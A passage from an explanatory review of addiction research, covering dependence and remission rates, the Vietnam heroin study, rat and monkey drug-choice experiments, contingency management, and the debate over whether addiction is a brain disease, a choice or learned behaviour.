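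Both surveys are also too old to be much of a guide to opioids today, because the interviews ended before illicit fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, spread through the American drug supply.

### Why tobacco ranks so high

Tobacco ranks highest in the table, even though nicotine barely intoxicates people. This is partly because the survey behind the 67.5% figure counted people as smokers only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, which left out those who tried a few and stopped. Anthony and colleagues included them and got a figure half as large.

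People also smoke far more often than they drink or take cocaine. Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016), in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users*, used the same survey as Lopez-Quintero and colleagues but looked at past-year use. About 80% of nicotine users took it every day, compared with 7% of drinkers. Among people who used a drug at least weekly, half of nicotine users and half of cocaine users were dependent, compared with 17% of cannabis users and 11% of drinkers. The cocaine figure is imprecise because it is based on only 58 weekly users.

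Nicotine's mild intoxication probably makes frequent use easier. A smoker can work, drive or look after children between cigarettes, and each cigarette is another chance to learn the habit. Among people who became dependent in the study by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, the median time from first use to dependence was about 27 years for nicotine and four years for cocaine. Ten years after first use, the two drugs had almost the same rate of dependence, so nicotine's higher eventual rate comes largely from people who smoke for decades.

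### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The best-known evidence that people can stop using heroin comes from American soldiers. In 1971 the US military began testing soldiers' urine for opiates before they left Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins drew a random sample of the Army enlisted men who came home that September and added more men who had tested positive. She and her colleagues interviewed about 900 of these men eight to twelve months after their return.

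Almost half of the random sample had tried heroin or another opiate in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted there. Anthony and colleagues point out that most of the soldiers who used these drugs therefore did not become dependent on them. Of those who became addicted in Vietnam, only about 5% were addicted again in their first months at home, and about 12% at any time in the first three years.

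One explanation is that the men had left behind the places, people, and boredom or fear they associated with the drug. This fits the evidence that craving depends on the setting. But other things also changed when they came home. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and so pure that most soldiers smoked it, whereas at home it was expensive and diluted, and users generally injected it. The soldiers also differed from the usual heroin user. Many would probably never have looked for the drug in an American city, and they had families and jobs to return to.

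Robins's study can't separate these explanations, because no group of soldiers experienced one change without the others. But it is evidence against the idea that the men stopped only because they couldn't get heroin. About half of those who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again at home, and most of them did not become addicted again.

Some critics concluded that the veterans "were never really addicted". Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, objects that if recovery proves a person was never an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover.

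### When do people stop?

In 1962 the researcher Charles Winick noticed that heroin users disappeared from the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics' list as they got older, with 73% gone by the age of 37. He assumed they had stopped using heroin, and called the process "maturing out". Heyman notes that Winick wrongly treated the list as a nearly complete record of American heroin addicts, so a missing name didn't show that someone had quit.

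In later surveys, researchers asked people directly about their drug use. They usually calculate remission as the share of people who have ever been dependent but have not met the criteria for dependence in the past year. If 12% of a population have ever been dependent and 4% still are, two-thirds of those who were ever dependent are in remission. They may still use the drug, and they may relapse the following year.

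Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, fitted curves to remission data that Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues took from the same national survey. Half of the people who became dependent on cocaine were in remission within four years, compared with six years for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. Since dependence on an illegal drug typically begins at about 20, Heyman concludes that most people who develop it have stopped by 30. But about 5% of those who had been dependent on cocaine were still dependent well into their forties, and more than 15% of those who had been dependent on alcohol were still drinking heavily well into their sixties.

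The curves show that roughly the same fraction of the people who are still dependent stop each year, however long they have been dependent. For cocaine, a half-life of four years means that about 16% stop each year. The half-lives for cannabis and alcohol are longer, with 11% and 4% stopping each year. If years of drug use made stopping steadily harder, these fractions should fall over time, but they don't seem to. Heyman uses this to argue that addiction is a matter of choice, which a later section discusses.

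People who stop are more likely to be married, better educated and free of other psychiatric problems. They often give money, fear of the law or wanting their children's respect as reasons. Most stop without professional help. Only 16% of the currently dependent people in the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. The Recovery Research Institute similarly reports that 60% of people in recovery had received no treatment for substance use. People in recovery often don't abstain completely, and the institute found that 32% had drunk heavily at least once in the past month.

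Some people who stop using one drug may switch to another. Heyman replies that dependence on illegal drugs as a whole falls sharply with age, which couldn't happen if people were only switching among illegal drugs. His argument doesn't rule out a switch to alcohol.

### Are the recovery rates too high?

Heilig and colleagues accept that many people recover, often without treatment, but think figures like Heyman's exaggerate how many recover from addiction in the usual clinical sense. They cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who qualified the first time should still qualify the second time, even if they had stopped drinking. About 90% of women and 95% of men recruited from treatment qualified again, compared with only about 30% of women and 65% of men in a sample from the general population.

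Some of the people who lost the diagnosis probably had mild problems that only just met the criteria the first time. Counting them as former addicts makes recovery look easier than it is. Others may have forgotten a real episode, and leaving them out makes recovery look rarer than it is, because they did recover. The study shows that the diagnosis is unreliable outside clinics, but not how far these two errors cancel out.

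Heilig and colleagues also point out that the remission figures omit opioids. People with opioid addiction die at about 15 times the rate of the general population, and among those still alive after 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30% have stably given up opioids. These outcomes are much worse than those in the Vietnam study, but abstinence is a stricter test than remission, and long studies of addiction have mostly followed people who entered treatment.

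Household surveys miss people who have died and generally leave out people in prison or without a home. Suppose 100 people become addicted and a survey reaches 80 of them, of whom 60 have stopped. The survey gives a remission rate of 75%. If the other 20 died of their addiction or are still addicted in prison, the true rate is 60%.

Heyman thinks surveys miss too few addicts to change the overall pattern. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which including people in institutions hardly changed the overall rate of dependence, but they warn that this may not be true of groups with high rates of imprisonment. Deaths matter more for heroin. Their survey found only 13 heroin users aged 45 to 54, and only one of them had ever been dependent, compared with almost a third of users aged 35 to 44. They suspect that many of the older dependent users had died.

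### How clinics and surveys can both be right

Doctors who treat addiction see many patients relapse, while surveys of the general population find that most people who become addicted recover. Both observations can be accurate, because people who stay addicted longer have more time to end up in a clinic.

Suppose 100 people in a city become addicted every year. Eighty of them stop after three years and 20 stay addicted for 30 years. After this has gone on for a few decades, the city has 240 addicted people in the short-term group (80 × 3) and 600 in the long-term group (20 × 30). Suppose also that people in the long-term group are more likely to seek help, so 20% of them are in treatment at any time, compared with 5% of the short-term group.

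| | Addicted for 3 years | Addicted for 30 years | Long-term share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases each year | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Addicted today | 240 | 600 | 71% |
| In treatment today | 12 | 120 | 91% |

After three years, 80% of the new cases will have stopped, but 82% of the 132 patients will still be addicted, even if their treatment does no harm.

Heyman found that addicts stop at a fairly steady yearly rate, so they don't fall neatly into short-term and long-term groups. If they did, the rate would drop once the short-term group had stopped. But the patients in older studies were the kinds of people who tend to stay addicted longest. According to Heyman, until the mid-1970s nearly all research followed people who had been in treatment, often in prison hospitals. In some studies, almost all of them were men with long arrest records and poor work histories, who were less likely to be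 married than other men.

### Who becomes addicted?

Heilig and colleagues report that studies of twins and adopted children suggest genes account for about half of the variation in people's risk of alcohol addiction, and more than half for opioid addiction. Many genes contribute, each with a small effect, and much of the risk is common to different drugs. A heritability of 50% describes variation across a population, not the chance that a person with an addicted parent will become addicted.

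People who start using illegal drugs before about 17 are more likely to have problems later, even when researchers allow for how long they have used drugs. In Anthony and colleagues' survey, almost 25% of cocaine users aged 15 to 24 had already been dependent, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 44. The youngest users had all started early, whereas some of the older users first tried cocaine as adults. Early use may itself raise the risk, but teenagers who try cocaine may also differ from those who don't.

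The same problem affects the evidence on psychiatric disorders. Among the weekly drinkers Cougle and colleagues studied, those with a depressive disorder had about 4.5 times the odds of being dependent on alcohol, but heavy drinking can also make people depressed. When they followed weekly drinkers who were not yet dependent, and adjusted for other differences between them, those with depression had 40% higher odds of later dependence. This is better evidence that depression contributes to dependence, but it suggests a much smaller effect.

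Addiction is also more common among people who are poor or out of work. Americans earning less than $20,000 a year had about twice the odds of ever having been dependent on an illegal or misused drug as those earning $70,000 or more. People who were out of work had more than three times the odds of people with jobs. Anthony and colleagues caution that a single survey can't show which came first, since addiction can lead to losing a job. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* similarly reports that, among people who had already tried cannabis or cocaine, those with more money and education had lower odds of becoming dependent, and unmarried people had higher odds.

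Warner, Kessler and Hughes (1995) found that different characteristics predicted who used drugs, which users became dependent, and who stayed dependent. In the 1990–92 survey, for example, men were more likely than women to have tried heroin, but men and women who had tried it were about equally likely to have become dependent. Nearly as many women as men had drunk alcohol, but 21% of the male drinkers had become dependent, compared with 9% of the female drinkers.

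## Do animals keep choosing a drug when something else is on offer?

People who give up drugs usually have something else to turn to, such as a job or a family, but most laboratory animals that take drugs don't. In the standard experiment, a rat or monkey lives alone with little to do except press a lever that sends a drug through a tube into its vein. Ahmed, Lenoir and Guillem (2013) argue in *Neurobiology of addiction versus drug use driven by lack of choice* that this design can mislead researchers, because taking cocaine in a bare cage may be a normal response to having no other choice.

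In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise used this design to give rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin, around the clock for 30 days. The cocaine rats alternated between binges and short breaks, stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their weight, and 90% of them died. The heroin rats gradually took more over the first two weeks but kept up their weight and grooming, and 36% died. These results show that rats will take enough of either drug to kill themselves, but not that they prefer it to everything else, especially as cocaine suppresses appetite and probably caused some of the weight loss directly.

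*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an early experiment in which rhesus monkeys could earn either cocaine or food, and had no other source of food. For eight days they almost always chose cocaine, and they lost 6–10% of their weight. In later studies, monkeys chose cocaine more often as the dose increased.

### Rat Park

In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested whether living in a cage contributed to rats' drug use. They built an enclosure of 8.8 square metres, nearly 200 times the floor area of the isolation cages, and furnished it with sawdust, boxes, tubes and a climbing pole. In the 1978 experiment, 22 rats of both sexes lived in this "Rat Park", and ten others lived alone in cages where they could not see each other.

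According to Gage and Sumnall's *Rat Park*, the rats had only morphine solution to drink for 57 days, apart from four days when they could choose water. The colony rats drank more morphine than the isolated rats then, averaging 18.6 mg each against 13.3 mg. The experimenters next put the rats through three-day cycles of no fluid, only morphine and only water, with occasional days of free choice. On those choice days the isolated rats drank more morphine than the colony rats, and they still did so in tests two and five weeks after the experimenters had taken the morphine away. The colony rats continued to drink some morphine, although popular accounts sometimes claim that they gave it up altogether.

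A follow-up in 1979 gave 36 rats that had never had morphine a morphine solution that was made steadily sweeter and weaker. Housing made a difference only when the solution was very sweet, and the difference was largest at the lowest dose of morphine. In 1981 the group raised rats in either kind of housing and moved half of them to the other kind at 65 days old. Rats living in the colony drank less morphine, wherever they had grown up.

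The experiments had serious flaws. Only two of the isolated females in the 1978 study survived to the end, and isolated females were the group that drank the most. The researchers weighed the bottles of isolated rats but counted drops automatically in the colony, so a leaking bottle could have looked like extra drinking. Colony females could become pregnant, and dominant rats might have kept others away from the drinking tube. The researchers also made many comparisons between small groups, which raises the chance of a false positive.

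Other laboratories got mixed results. Petrie (1996) repeated the 1979 study with two ways of measuring intake. His colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's, but his isolated rats drank much less. Petrie pointed out that the supplier's strain of rats had changed in the meantime. Gage and Sumnall describe an earlier experiment in which housing did not affect morphine drinking, and rats from the richer environment drank more cocaine. But *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989) found that isolated rats quickly learned to press for cocaine, while rats housed with others often didn't.

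Housing probably does affect how much of a drug rats take, but these studies can't show by how much or why. A colony offers space, company, mates and things to climb all at once. Choice experiments avoid this problem by letting the animal choose between the drug and one other reward at a time.

### Sweet water against cocaine

In Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between cocaine and saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. In their paper, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, one lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein and the other gave the rats 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Choosing one reward meant giving up the other. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty.

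Overall, 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. Most developed the preference by the second day, whereas rats that could get only cocaine took until day 11 to reliably prefer its lever to one that did nothing. Sugar water worked as well as saccharin, but plain water did not, so the rats weren't just thirsty. The rats became sensitized to cocaine but did not switch to it.

A history of heavy use made little difference. Eleven rats could take cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg a day. After ten days of choosing between the two levers, none preferred cocaine.

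Animals generally prefer quick rewards, and the rats could taste saccharin less than two seconds after pressing the lever, whereas cocaine took about six seconds to act. Lenoir and colleagues therefore delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it to cocaine. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, did not change their preference either.

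But those rats had already learned to prefer the saccharin lever before the delays began, and some of that preference may have been habit. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, recall an earlier experiment in which thirsty rats preferred water to cocaine and kept preferring it even after they had drunk their fill. So habit, which the habit theory says can lead a rat to take cocaine, can apparently also lead it to turn cocaine down.

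### What is cocaine worth to a rat?

The number of presses required affects rats' choices much more than delay does. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) kept cocaine at two presses and gradually raised the number required for sweet water. The rats chose the two equally often when sweet water required about 16 presses, eight times as many as cocaine. At 32 presses, ten of 11 rats had switched to cocaine. When the experimenters diluted the saccharin in the water to less than a hundredth of its usual strength, rats valued it about the same as cocaine. Some monkey studies that found a preference for cocaine had required ten times as many presses for food as for the drug.

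The same paper shows that testing a drug with only one lever can exaggerate how much rats value it. When each reward took more presses than the last, rats would press about twice as many times for a dose of cocaine as for a drink of sweet water before they gave up. Yet most of the same rats chose sweet water when they could have only one. Cocaine builds up in the body and makes a rat more active, so the rat presses more. When the experimenters added a ten-minute break after each reward, the rats would press about the same number of times for either one.

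The breaks also raise an objection to the choice experiments, because people on a cocaine binge don't usually wait ten minutes and sober up before deciding whether to have more. In *Choosing under the influence*, Vandaele, Cantin and colleagues (2015) found that a drug's influence on competing rewards at the moment of choice is a major reason the setting affects what rats choose. But in the 2007 study, rats switched to saccharin after an hour of free access to cocaine, so being under the influence doesn't always make them choose the drug.

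A few rats keep choosing cocaine over saccharin. Cantin and colleagues found 16 of them among the 184 rats that the laboratory had tested over five years, and even among the heaviest past users they made up less than 15%. These rats drank as much saccharin as the others when it was the only option, so they didn't dislike it. But they pressed for their sample of cocaine after 16 seconds on average, while the others took 54. Three of them still preferred cocaine when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar.

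Cantin and colleagues compare these rats to the minority of people who become addicted after trying cocaine. But the share of rats that prefer cocaine depends on how sweet the alternative is and how much work it takes to get, and a 0.2% saccharin solution has no obvious human equivalent. Cantin and colleagues also acknowledge that many people who try cocaine may avoid addiction because they never use very much.

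Heroin competes better than cocaine with nondrug rewards. Lenoir, Cantin and colleagues (2013), in *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative*, found that the share of rats preferring heroin to saccharin rose from 11% to 51% after the heaviest heroin use. The change lasted after the rats recovered from withdrawal. Heavy past use can therefore make rats more likely to choose a drug, though it barely did so with cocaine.

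### Company against drugs

Sweet water is an odd alternative to offer in a study of addiction, since few people give up heroin for a sweet drink. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and others at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) offered rats company instead. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), a rat could press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin, or another to open a door to a second rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

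The result held for both sexes, for different doses, and for rats with high scores on tests of addiction-like behaviour. Rats chose company less often when it came after a delay or with a punishment. But the rats that seemed most addicted were no more likely than the others to switch back to the drug under those conditions.

Choosing company over the drug also affected later craving. In rats, and in some people, drug craving grows over the first weeks of abstinence. To measure it, the experimenters counted how often rats pressed for methamphetamine in half an hour. Rats that had simply lost access to the drug pressed about 15 to 25 times on the first day of abstinence and 35 to 38 times on day 15. Rats that had been choosing company instead of the drug pressed about 20 times on both days. They were still willing to work for methamphetamine, even though they had turned it down almost every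 time they could have company.

*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) links company more directly to the brain's reward system. It reports that certain neurons became active when rats met younger rats, and that the rats worked to stimulate those neurons themselves. Company and drugs seem to compete partly within the same system, which may help explain how one can displace the other.

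Rats don't always prefer company to a drug, however. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, offered 32 male rats a choice between alcohol and a cagemate, and 28 preferred alcohol. In another experiment, with an unfamiliar partner, all 32 preferred alcohol. Rats that lived alone worked more than twice as hard for company as rats that lived in groups, but they chose alcohol just as often. The isolated rats became indifferent between the two only when alcohol required 14 times as many presses as company.

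| Drug | Alternative | How often the drug won |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Saccharin | 9% of rats; under 15% after the heaviest use |
| Heroin | Saccharin | 11% of rats, rising to 51% after the heaviest use |
| Alcohol | Saccharin | About 15% of rats |
| Methamphetamine | Another rat | Under 10% of choices |
| Alcohol | Another rat | 88% of rats in one experiment, 100% in another |

It seems unlikely that alcohol is simply more rewarding than methamphetamine. The two laboratories used different strains of rat, and company seems to have been a weak reward in the alcohol experiments, at least for rats that lived in groups. Augier and colleagues suggest instead that alcohol and company may affect each other in some special way. Either way, it is too simple to say that rats prefer company to drugs. Company can even encourage drug use. *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young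 Adult Male Rats* reports that rats took more cocaine when it came together with contact with another rat.

### An alternative that does the same job

A reward may compete better with a drug if it meets the same need. Kearns, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *Demand for heroin in rats*, tested this by making rats press a lever regularly to avoid electric shocks. The rats could also press a second lever for heroin, and the number of presses required rose over several weeks from one to 128. Some of the rats had a third lever that gave two minutes of safety from the shocks and always required six presses.

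Rats that could work for safety gave up heroin at lower work requirements than rats with no alternative. They also earned more safety as heroin took more work to get. Access to safety reduced how hard they would work for heroin about as much as a supply of easily earned heroin did in another group. This suggests that the rats were taking heroin partly to relieve pain or stress, as many people do.

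Saccharin did not have this effect. Female rats took more heroin when saccharin was also available, but each group contained only six or seven females, and there was no statistically significant difference in how well they kept up their intake as each dose required more work. Economists would call safety a substitute for heroin, as tea is for coffee. Saccharin may be closer to a complement, like milk, which people want more of when they have coffee.

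In *Alternative Models of Addiction*, Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015) take the choice experiments as evidence that a drug's direct effect on the reward system does not determine whether an animal takes it. The result depends on what else the animal can get and how hard it has to work for it, as with the rats that preferred sugar pellets to brain stimulation.

### Crack or cash?

Carl Hart and his colleagues at Columbia University offered similar choices to people who regularly smoked crack cocaine and were not seeking treatment. The participants lived on a hospital ward, where on a typical day they smoked a sample dose without seeing how big it was. They then had several chances to choose between another dose of the same size and $5 in cash or store vouchers, paid when they left. They usually chose crack when the dose was large, but more often took the $5 when it was small. When Hart's group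 later raised the offer to $20, participants almost always took the money.

These people could turn down more crack, even just after smoking some, for a reward that was days or weeks away. But they could spend the cash on crack later, and the ward had no dealers or friends who were smoking. Users also differ in how they choose. Cantin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people dependent on cocaine chose it over money more often than long-term users who were not dependent, however much money was offered.

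Contingency management treats addiction by offering patients the same kind of choice. They give urine samples, often two or three times a week, and earn a voucher or a chance to win a prize for each drug-free sample. In many programmes the reward grows with each clean sample and drops back after a positive one. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 people with cocaine dependence received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers. The voucher group stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of those without vouchers.

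The benefit shrinks after the rewards stop. In 2014 Lois Benishek and colleagues pooled trials of the version with prizes and found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations on abstinence at the end of treatment, which means that a typical patient who could win prizes did better than about two-thirds of those who couldn't. The effect was 0.33 up to three months later and had disappeared by six months. A larger analysis by Meredith Ginley and colleagues in 2021, covering 23 trials of various kinds of contingency management, found a longer-lasting benefit. At follow-up, typically about six months after treatment, patients who had received incentives had 22% higher odds of being abstinent. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 44%, so the lasting benefit could be very small.

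Vouchers can compete with cocaine only while the clinic provides them, so patients need another reason to stay off the drug afterwards. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining the payments with rewards that matter to each patient, partly because of the rat experiments on social contact, but the idea is still a hypothesis.

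## Is addiction a brain disease, a choice or a product of learning?

NIDA defines addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disease in which people seek and use drugs compulsively despite the harm. Researchers have argued for almost thirty years about whether this definition fits the behaviour. Someone who takes $20 instead of crack, or stays off cocaine to earn vouchers, has some control over their drug use.

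### The brain disease model

Alan Leshner, then the director of NIDA, argued in *Science* in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease because it involves changes in the brain's structure and function. People may start taking drugs by choice, he said, but telling an addict to stop is like telling a smoker not to have emphysema. His successor, Nora Volkow, points to damage in the prefrontal cortex. Lewis (2017), a critic of the disease model, writes in *Addiction and the Brain* that Volkow and others think addicted people eventually pursue the drug whether or not they still desire it.

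In 2000 McLellan and colleagues compared addiction with diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma. Genes, surroundings and personal choices contribute to all four conditions, and the researchers found similar rates of relapse and of keeping to treatment. Type 2 diabetes is still a disease when a poor diet has helped cause it.

The model also had a political purpose. Leshner had seen campaigns win research money by showing members of Congress brain scans of people with schizophrenia. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* (Satel and Lilienfeld, 2014) also quotes Bob Schuster, an earlier head of NIDA, who did not think addiction was a disease but was happy to have the idea "for selling it to Congress".

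Heilig and colleagues defend a more modest version of the brain disease view. They argue that existing vulnerabilities and long drug use impair people's ability to choose, so they more often make choices that harm them. They don't claim that this ability is lost or that addiction is always chronic. They treat "disease" as a practical label for a group of problems that seriously impair people and that doctors can often treat.

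### How good choices can add up to a bad life

Heyman thinks the ordinary psychology of choice can explain addiction without any disease. A drug brings its benefits at once and its harms later. Taking it can therefore be the best option each time a person chooses, even though regular use makes all their later options worse.

Suppose an ordinary day is worth 10 to someone who has not used a drug in the past ten days, and a day with the drug is worth 13. Each day of use leaves the person with less money, worse health and more arguments at home, which lowers the value of each of the next ten days by 1, whatever the person does on those days.

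| Days of use in the past ten | Value of today with the drug | Value of today without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

The drug is always worth 3 more than the alternative, so someone who picks the better option each day will use it every day. They end up with 3 a day, when they could have had 10. Each use adds 3 that day but takes away a total of 10 over the next ten days.

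Stopping leaves a daily user worse off at first and better off later. They get 0 on the first day, 1 on the second and 2 on the third, instead of the 3 a day they would have had by carrying on. Their total catches up only after a week, at 21. On each of those days, using the drug would still have been worth 3 more than going without. To quit, the person has to compare whole weeks or months instead of single days, and Heyman thinks concern for their family, reputation or future helps them do this.

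Experiments show that such traps can work. Heyman and Richard Herrnstein gave subjects a task in which they would earn the least by following the matching law, that is, by dividing their choices in proportion to what each option had been paying. The subjects drifted into matching anyway, and their earnings fell. In another experiment, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to take the option that was better at the moment but worse overall. This result also fits the view of Heilig and colleagues, because drug use might have made those people worse at choosing.

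The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had proposed a bolder choice theory in 1988, called rational addiction. In their theory, a person knows that using a drug today will increase tomorrow's desire for it and may do lasting harm, but uses it anyway because the plan as a whole seems worthwhile. In the example above, a person who cared equally about every day would never start, but someone who cared only a quarter as much about later days as about today would count the loss from each use as 2.5, less than the gain of 3, and would knowingly use the drug.

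Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that smokers will cut down when they hear that cigarettes will cost more next year, before the price goes up. Cutting down early would be evidence of foresight, but a smoker who regretted starting might do the same. Heyman rejects the theory because most addicts eventually quit, which he takes as a sign that the drug was doing them more harm than good. Becker and Murphy could answer that a new job or a child had given them more to lose, so their earlier drug use was not necessarily a mistake.

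### Learning and distress

Lewis, a neuroscientist, accepts that addiction changes the brain but thinks the changes are what learning normally produces. When people pursue any goal often and with strong feelings, the connections between their neurons adapt to it. He compares addiction to falling in love, which also involves dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and can make people obsessive and careless of the consequences. Addiction is harder to break than most habits partly because the drug wears off within hours, often leaving the person ashamed or in withdrawal, and they soon want it again. Lewis calls the result "deep learning", meaning a habit that forms fast and becomes very hard to change.

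The psychologist Lee Hogarth puts less weight on habit. Pickard, in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, draws on his work to argue that most drug use in addiction is goal-directed, meaning that people use a drug for what they expect it to do. They often expect it to relieve distress. People who say they use drugs to cope tend to have more severe addictions, though the causation could run the other way, since a severe addiction gives people more to cope with. Pickard suggests that it runs both ways. Distress leads to drug use, which leads to debt, illness or shame, and these cause more distress. The loop can continue long after the original trouble has passed, even if nothing is wrong with the person's brain.

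Some evidence in earlier sections supports Hogarth. Heavy drinkers showed no general loss of planning, and rats gave up heroin more readily when they could earn safety from electric shocks. If the rats' heroin use had become a habit independent of its purpose, it should have been less sensitive to another way of getting relief.

### Pickard's many reasons

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks no single theory fits everyone with an addiction. Her book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), takes its title from experiments in which isolated rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they died. If a person in the same position took the cocaine, it would hardly be surprising and would not show that their brain was diseased. Qubit's *Élet a ketrecben* (2026) applies the title's question to very poor communities in Hungary, where researchers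 found that people used drugs more to get through the day than for pleasure.

Jacobin's *We’re Thinking About Addiction Entirely Wrong* (2026) quotes Pickard's definition of addiction as drug use that persists despite costs so severe and evident that it counts profoundly against the person's own good. People may continue for many reasons, including wanting relief from distress, being in denial about the costs, or seeing being an addict as part of who they are. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017), Pickard says staff at a clinic where she worked often regarded addiction as a form of self-harm. She allows that a brain disease may explain some cases.

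Her definition makes addiction depend on what a person values. An extract from the book, *Addiction is puzzling. Scientists are trying to understand why*, discusses the guitarist Keith Richards, who was at times physically dependent on heroin, meaning that he would go through withdrawal if he stopped. He said he never had a problem with drugs, only with the police. If drugs improved his life by his own standards, he was dependent but not addicted, like a patient who can work and sleep because opioids relieve their severe pain. If he was in denial about the harm drugs did him, he may have been addicted.

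But a drug may change someone's values, as Hibbard feared methamphetamine would change his. Suppose a father gradually stops caring about his children after years of heavy drug use. By his present values, losing touch with them does him little harm, so he might no longer count as addicted. To avoid that result, Pickard would have to explain why the father's earlier values should matter more than his present ones.

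Publishers Weekly's review of the book (2025) praises its breadth, but a theory that allows so many possible reasons could explain any case after the fact. Researchers could test it more easily by identifying a person's main reason first and then predicting what would help. For example, someone who drinks to relieve anxiety should drink less when the anxiety eases, while someone who drinks to punish themselves might not.

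Heilig and colleagues argued before the book appeared that poverty, company and self-image can affect drug use only by affecting the brain, so explanations based on these factors, including the book's, don't compete with neuroscience. Pickard agrees, but replies that the brain is involved in everything people do, so its involvement can't make addiction a disease.

### Does a brain change show a disease?

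Satel and Lilienfeld point out that learning a language changes the brain too. They accept that addiction is a disorder and that some brain changes make quitting difficult, but they think psychological and social causes usually matter more for treatment.

A brain can be unusual without being diseased. Left-handedness is unusual but healthy, whereas tooth decay is a disease even where almost everyone has it. To show that addiction is a brain disease in the strong sense, researchers would need to show that something in the brain has stopped working properly and that this fault causes the drug use.

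Pickard uses a story by Jerry Wakefield to explain how behaviour can go badly wrong without such a fault. A newly hatched gosling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, normally its mother. If it sees a fox first, it follows the fox and gets eaten, though its brain may have worked normally in an unlucky setting. Similarly, ordinary human learning may go wrong when people have purer drugs, and faster ways of taking them, than their ancestors had.

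Two better candidates for a fault are the loss of grey matter in advanced alcohol addiction and dopamine systems that have become excessively sensitive to drug cues. In 2013 Heyman wrote that no published study had shown that drug-induced brain changes lead to compulsive use. Lüscher's laboratory has since found something close to this in mice. When the experimenters strengthened certain connections in the mice's brains, the mice persisted despite shocks. But these mice had taken no drug, and a stronger connection is not necessarily a fault, since connections also strengthen when animals learn.

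Scans of people are harder to interpret. İçer (2026) notes in *Beyond the brain circuit* that most studies compare people at a single time, so they can't show whether a difference came before or after the drug use. Lewis cites research in which people's grey matter returned to normal within a year of giving up drugs, and rose above normal in those who stayed off them for longer. He thinks this reflects learning. But people also recover from diseases, and those who managed to stay off drugs may have had more grey matter to begin with.

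Heilig and colleagues admit that no scan can reliably identify an addicted brain, but point out that doctors don't use scans to diagnose migraine or schizophrenia either. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a brain disease must involve a visible lesion, but it doesn't settle whether addicted brains are malfunctioning or have learned something harmful.

### Does responding to incentives rule out compulsion?

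Whether addiction is compulsive depends on what "compulsion" means. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands until the skin breaks, even though they want to stop, and they become more anxious if they resist. Heilig and colleagues say that addiction researchers usually mean inflexible drug use that continues despite serious harm, such as drinking with a damaged liver, whether or not the drinker wants to stop. Some researchers use the word for automatic habits, and critics often take it to mean an urge that nobody could resist.

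Most addicted people can resist drugs at least some of the time, as their responses to vouchers and cash show. Even a strong preference for a drug can come and go. In 1940 Spragg found that chimpanzees dependent on morphine chose it over a banana during withdrawal but normally preferred the banana. Heilig and colleagues say that addiction theorists never meant that people literally cannot do otherwise. But Leshner's comparison of addiction with emphysema suggests that he did mean something like this, because no reward can make a person's lungs recover.

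However, as Robinson and Berridge pointed out, an urge doesn't have to be irresistible for someone to give in eventually. Suppose a person who has just quit feels 100 separate urges in a month and has a 99.9% chance of resisting each one. They have about a 90% chance of getting through the month. If the chance of resisting each urge falls to 99%, their chance of getting through the month falls to about 37%. They would still turn down the drug almost every time, so a laboratory test with a few choices would hardly detect the change.

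Heilig and colleagues make a similar point when they say that addiction undermines choice without destroying it. Satel and Lilienfeld reject the brain disease model but say much the same about brain changes. They emphasize more the calmer periods between binges, when addicted people worry about jobs and schools and can decide to get help.

### Does relapse rule out choice?

Many people sincerely decide to stop and then use the drug again within days, perhaps because they change their minds. On Sunday a drinker thinks about the coming year and resolves to quit, but on Friday he thinks about the coming evening and decides one drink is worth it. Heyman's theory explains this change of mind well, and the drinker chooses on both days.

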